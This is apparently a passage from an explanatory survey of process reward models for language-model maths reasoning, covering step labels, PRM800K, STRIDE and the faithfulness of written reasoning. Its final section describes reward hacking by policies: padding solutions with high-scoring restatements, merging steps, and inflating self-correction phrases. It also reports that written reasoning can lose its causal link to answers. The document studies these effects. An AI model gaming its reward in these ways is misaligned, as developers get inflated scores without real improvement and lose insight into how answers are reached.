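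OpenAI then used harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a competition maths solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions ended in a wrong answer but had a high score from the current process reward model, so the model must have scored at least one wrong step too highly in each.

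To compare whole solutions, the team multiplied the step scores, treating each as the probability that the step is correct. A solution with step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20 therefore scores 0.19. The product also penalises length, since five steps at 0.97 give 0.86 and twenty give 0.54. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, an outcome reward model was right 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

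The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at a smaller scale. They trained small models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Both experiments multiplied the step scores into a single score per solution, so the results show that step labels improve a scalar score. They are not evidence against using a scalar score.

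### Deciding when a partial solution is correct

After a mistake, it is unclear what a correct step would be. If a solution wrongly concludes that x = 5 and then correctly works out that 2x = 10, the second step is fine on its own but wrong about the problem. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid this difficulty by labelling partial solutions instead of individual steps. The label y(t) is 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Adding steps cannot remove an error, so

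y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

and the label of the complete solution is the largest of all the labels. A five-step solution that goes wrong at step 3 gets the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, even if the arithmetic in the last two steps is perfect. Scoring the steps then amounts to finding the first error. The definition assumes that a solution never goes back to repair a mistake, and the team needs an extra transformation for solutions that do.

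Math-Shepherd, a common way to label steps automatically, instead has a language model continue a partial solution several times and records how often it reaches the right answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish this measure, the step's value, from whether the step is correct. The value can be high for a wrong step if the model usually notices and fixes the mistake, and low for a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard.

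Jia and colleagues train a process reward model using only the correctness of final answers. The model gives each partial solution a probability of error, p(t), and the training loss compares a weighted average of these probabilities with the known outcome:

Σ w(t) p(t), where w(t) = e^(p(t)/α) / Σ e^(p(j)/α)

The weights favour the partial solutions that look most wrong, and a smaller α favours them more strongly. With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.90 when α is 0.1. Taking the maximum would follow the definition more closely, but it failed in practice. The last partial solution is the complete one, so the model learned to predict the outcome from it alone and gave all the earlier ones a trivial value.

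### One reward for good and bad steps

Reinforcement learning with one reward per response pushes every step in the same direction. To see how often this is a mistake, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to maths problems from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had a language model judge each step. The table covers the 997 solutions in their published counts.

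| Type of solution | Solutions | Steps | Steps pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, some steps wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 wrong steps rewarded |
| Wrong answer, all steps correct | 18 | 101 | 101 correct steps penalised |
| Wrong answer, some steps wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,521 correct steps penalised |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. In right-answer solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but rewarded, and in wrong-answer solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct but penalised.

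The second figure depends on the definition of a correct step. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a sound step after a mistake counted as correct. Under Jia's definition, every step after the first mistake belongs to a flawed solution, so the figure would be lower. The judge also made errors, even though it saw the right answer. Valid steps cannot lead to a wrong answer, so it probably missed a mistake in each of the 18 solutions that had a wrong answer but no steps marked wrong, unless the solution was cut short.

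Some of the misdirected pushes also cancel out. GRPO measures rewards relative to the group's average, so the pushes within a group add up to zero. If a correct first step appears in all eight responses, the successes push it up and the failures push it down, with no overall effect. Wrong steps that often accompany right answers are a bigger problem, because training keeps reinforcing them.

Xie and colleagues then tested whether separate rewards for each step would help. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each training problem, and a language model matched each item to the step it concerned. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average accuracy of 67.3% over six maths benchmarks. Adding one checklist score for the whole response raised this to 69.0%, and attaching the scores to individual steps raised it to 72.5%. The last two methods used the same checklists and judge, so the difference between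 them came from how they turned the judgments into rewards.

Scores given to individual steps may not reflect whether the reasoning is valid. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to maths and coding problems and had people rate the validity of the reasoning, with help from automatic checkers. They then scored the solutions with a final-answer reward and two process reward models. All three scores tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning. Solutions with sound reasoning and a small slip at the end scored about as low as thoroughly bad ones, and lucky guesses scored about as high as good solutions.

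This is true by design for the final-answer reward, so the result for the process reward models is more informative. The researchers suggest that such models inherit the bias from training data labelled by final answers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the two models learned from the human step labels in PRM800K.

### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

Valid steps may still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether training on final answers makes written reasoning more useful, with two scores:

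- **Causal importance:** The researchers cut the reasoning off after the first k words or parts of words and measured how likely the model then was to give its original answer. They compared this with the probability after the full reasoning and averaged the difference over all k. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability before reasoning and throughout, the score is zero.
- **Sufficiency:** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

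Neither score measures whether the steps are valid. The second is also lenient, since reasoning can pass with some of its steps missing.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of 40 tasks, such as geometry, puzzles and matrix operations, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

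Reasoning often seems to lose its influence because the model doesn't need it. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, training with reasoning raised average accuracy by 18 points. This loss of influence is still a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer.

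Yu and colleagues found two remedies. In eight tasks with low scores, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. With 64 examples, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the final-answer reward. Adding either one usually improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. The combined reward was still one number per response, but it encouraged checkable reasoning because it included a measure of it, which the original reward lacked.

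### Does a single number lose too much information?

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection to scalar rewards, which applies even when each step gets its own score. A policy solving 2x + 5 = 13 might add 5 instead of subtracting it and write 2x = 13 + 5, or it might skip the algebra and write x = 3. Both steps could score 0.2, and the number doesn't show how the mistakes differ or how to correct them.

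They express this with a standard inequality from information theory:

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

Here R is the reward and Z is the ideal guidance for the policy. The inequality means that the information the reward carries about this guidance, I(R; Z), cannot exceed the reward's entropy, H(R), which measures how unpredictable the reward is. For a reward that is always 0 or 1, H(R) is at most one bit.

The policy does not have to reconstruct its mistake from the reward, even though different mistakes can receive the same number. The text of the response is already available in training, so the reward only has to determine whether that text becomes more or less likely. Suppose the policy writes the correct step, 2x = 8, with probability 40%, 2x = 18 with probability 40%, and x = 3 with probability 20%. In the simplified model of reinforcement learning from the RewardBench 2 section, the push on each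 step is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

| Step | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.19 |
| 2x = 18 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.13 |
| x = 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

The two mistakes get the same reward, and both become rarer. Each 0-or-1 reward carries at most one bit, but training uses a very large number of them. In principle, a reward that ranks responses usefully can therefore teach the policy to avoid mistakes that the reward doesn't identify.

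The lost information matters more for how quickly the policy learns. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution is right only 12% of the time. In 35% of groups of eight solutions, all eight are wrong and receive the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Successful solutions also give only a weak signal about each step, because the final answer is right just 13.5% of the time when a particular step is right, and never when it is wrong. A perfect step score would always distinguish right steps from wrong ones, so the policy would need far fewer samples to learn which steps to change. On problems that the policy almost never solves, it may learn nothing from a final-answer reward in any practical amount of training.

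Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) extend the information argument in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* by proving that different internal computations can produce the same text. Any reward based only on the text must therefore score them equally. This matters much more for determining whether the written reasoning produced the answer than for deciding whether the written steps are valid.

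Their solution is a small reward model that reads the policy's internal activity, including its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Adding its score to GRPO's reward raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 33.4% to 34.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and from 45.5% to 45.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one. This score is also a single number per solution, and the reward model learned to assign it by comparing solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't.

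### Giving the learner feedback in words

Zhang and colleagues' own method, STRIDE, gives the policy written feedback on its mistakes. Unlike the critiques of a generative reward model, this feedback is for the policy to read. STRIDE alternates between three kinds of training:

1. The policy trains with GRPO on whether its final answers are right.
2. A second language model, the critic, comments on each step of a solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Its reward depends only on whether that overall decision is right.
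3. When all of the policy's attempts at a problem fail and the critic recognises this, STRIDE finds the first step that the critic called wrong. The policy then tries again from that step and from each earlier one, with the critic's comments in its prompt.

The third stage rewards the new attempts only for reaching the right answer. If the comments are misleading and every attempt fails, the policy does not change. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained in different ways.

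| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | 74.6% |
| Plus restarts from the failed step, without comments | 74.8% |
| Plus restarts from the failed step, with comments | 78.5% |
| Plus restarts from every step up to the failure, without comments | 79.1% |
| Reward for the final answer and a numerical score for each step | 81.4% |
| STRIDE: restarts from every step up to the failure, with comments | 84.6% |
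| STRIDE plus numerical step scores | 82.6% |

Written comments raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the policy restarted from one step and by 5.5 points when it restarted from several. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since the final-answer method's accuracy stayed at 74.4% to 75.2% when given the same computing time as STRIDE.

However, numerical step scores alone produced 6.8 of STRIDE's 10 points of improvement, so the policy can learn much of what it needs from numbers. STRIDE also updates the policy with a reward of 0 or 1. The comments help because they make the policy more likely to write a correct solution, which the reward can then reinforce. On problems the policy had always failed, 6.8% of restarted attempts succeeded with comments and 3.8% without. This fits the view that scalar rewards mainly limit how fast a policy learns.

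The advantage was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, which averaged 32.3% over five maths benchmarks with final-answer rewards, 33.5% with step scores and 36.0% with STRIDE. The averages varied by about two points between training runs, so the advantage over step scores is uncertain. STRIDE also depends on the quality of the critic. With a critic frozen before any training, the Qwen policy reached only 75.2%.

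### Cost, transfer and exploitation

Step labels are expensive. OpenAI collected almost 1.1 million of them and discarded about a quarter, including those it had gathered only for quality control. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. In the DeepMind study, cleaning removed about 20% of the annotated solutions and left 1,560.

Automatic labels are cheaper, and a proof checker can make them more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language. This method works only where someone can express the steps formally.

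Process reward models also tend to do worse on problems harder than those they were trained on. ProcessBench tests whether a model accepts correct solutions and finds the first error in flawed ones, and combines the two success rates into a score from 0 to 100. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one with their own method and the other with Math-Shepherd's automatic labels.

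| Problems | Jia and colleagues' method | Math-Shepherd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 65.7 | 59.2 |
| Competition maths | 48.7 | 31.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.2 | 12.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.9 | 8.1 |

The last two sets contain the hardest problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier work that found the same weakness. In that work, language models prompted to criticise each step did better than process reward models.

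Outside maths, it may not be clear which steps are correct. An agent's web search or program edit, for example, can be reasonable without being right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers of process reward models for agents have to estimate an action's value from the final outcome. The paper proposes replacing learned step scores with checks run by a program, such as whether a step returns the declared type of data. These checks are hard to exploit, but they cover only the parts of the task that a program can specify.

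Step scores also give the policy new ways to exploit the reward. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the policy adds five restatements of known facts that each score 0.99. The effect on the solution's reward depends on how developers combine the scores.

| Combined by | Original solution | With five restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.10 | 7.05 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.88 |
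| Product | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Padding a flawed solution with extra steps can raise the sum or average of its step scores, even though the error is still there. Padding doesn't raise the product or the minimum, but the product penalizes sound solutions for having more steps. Three sound steps at 0.9 give a product of 0.73, while the same reasoning written as one step at 0.9 scores 0.90, so the policy can gain by merging its steps.

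Xie and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour. With one checklist score for the whole response, the policy averaged 25.4 self-correcting phrases per response, up from 0.9 before training. Attaching the scores to steps lowered this to 14.8. But when the researchers stopped comparing each step's score with the scores for the same step in other responses, the policy began writing its solutions as a single step, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

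These weaknesses do less harm when the policy is fixed and the reward model is only used to choose among its solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores help most in choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search for one. They found that rewards for the final outcome sometimes work better in reinforcement learning, where the policy can adapt to errors in the scores.
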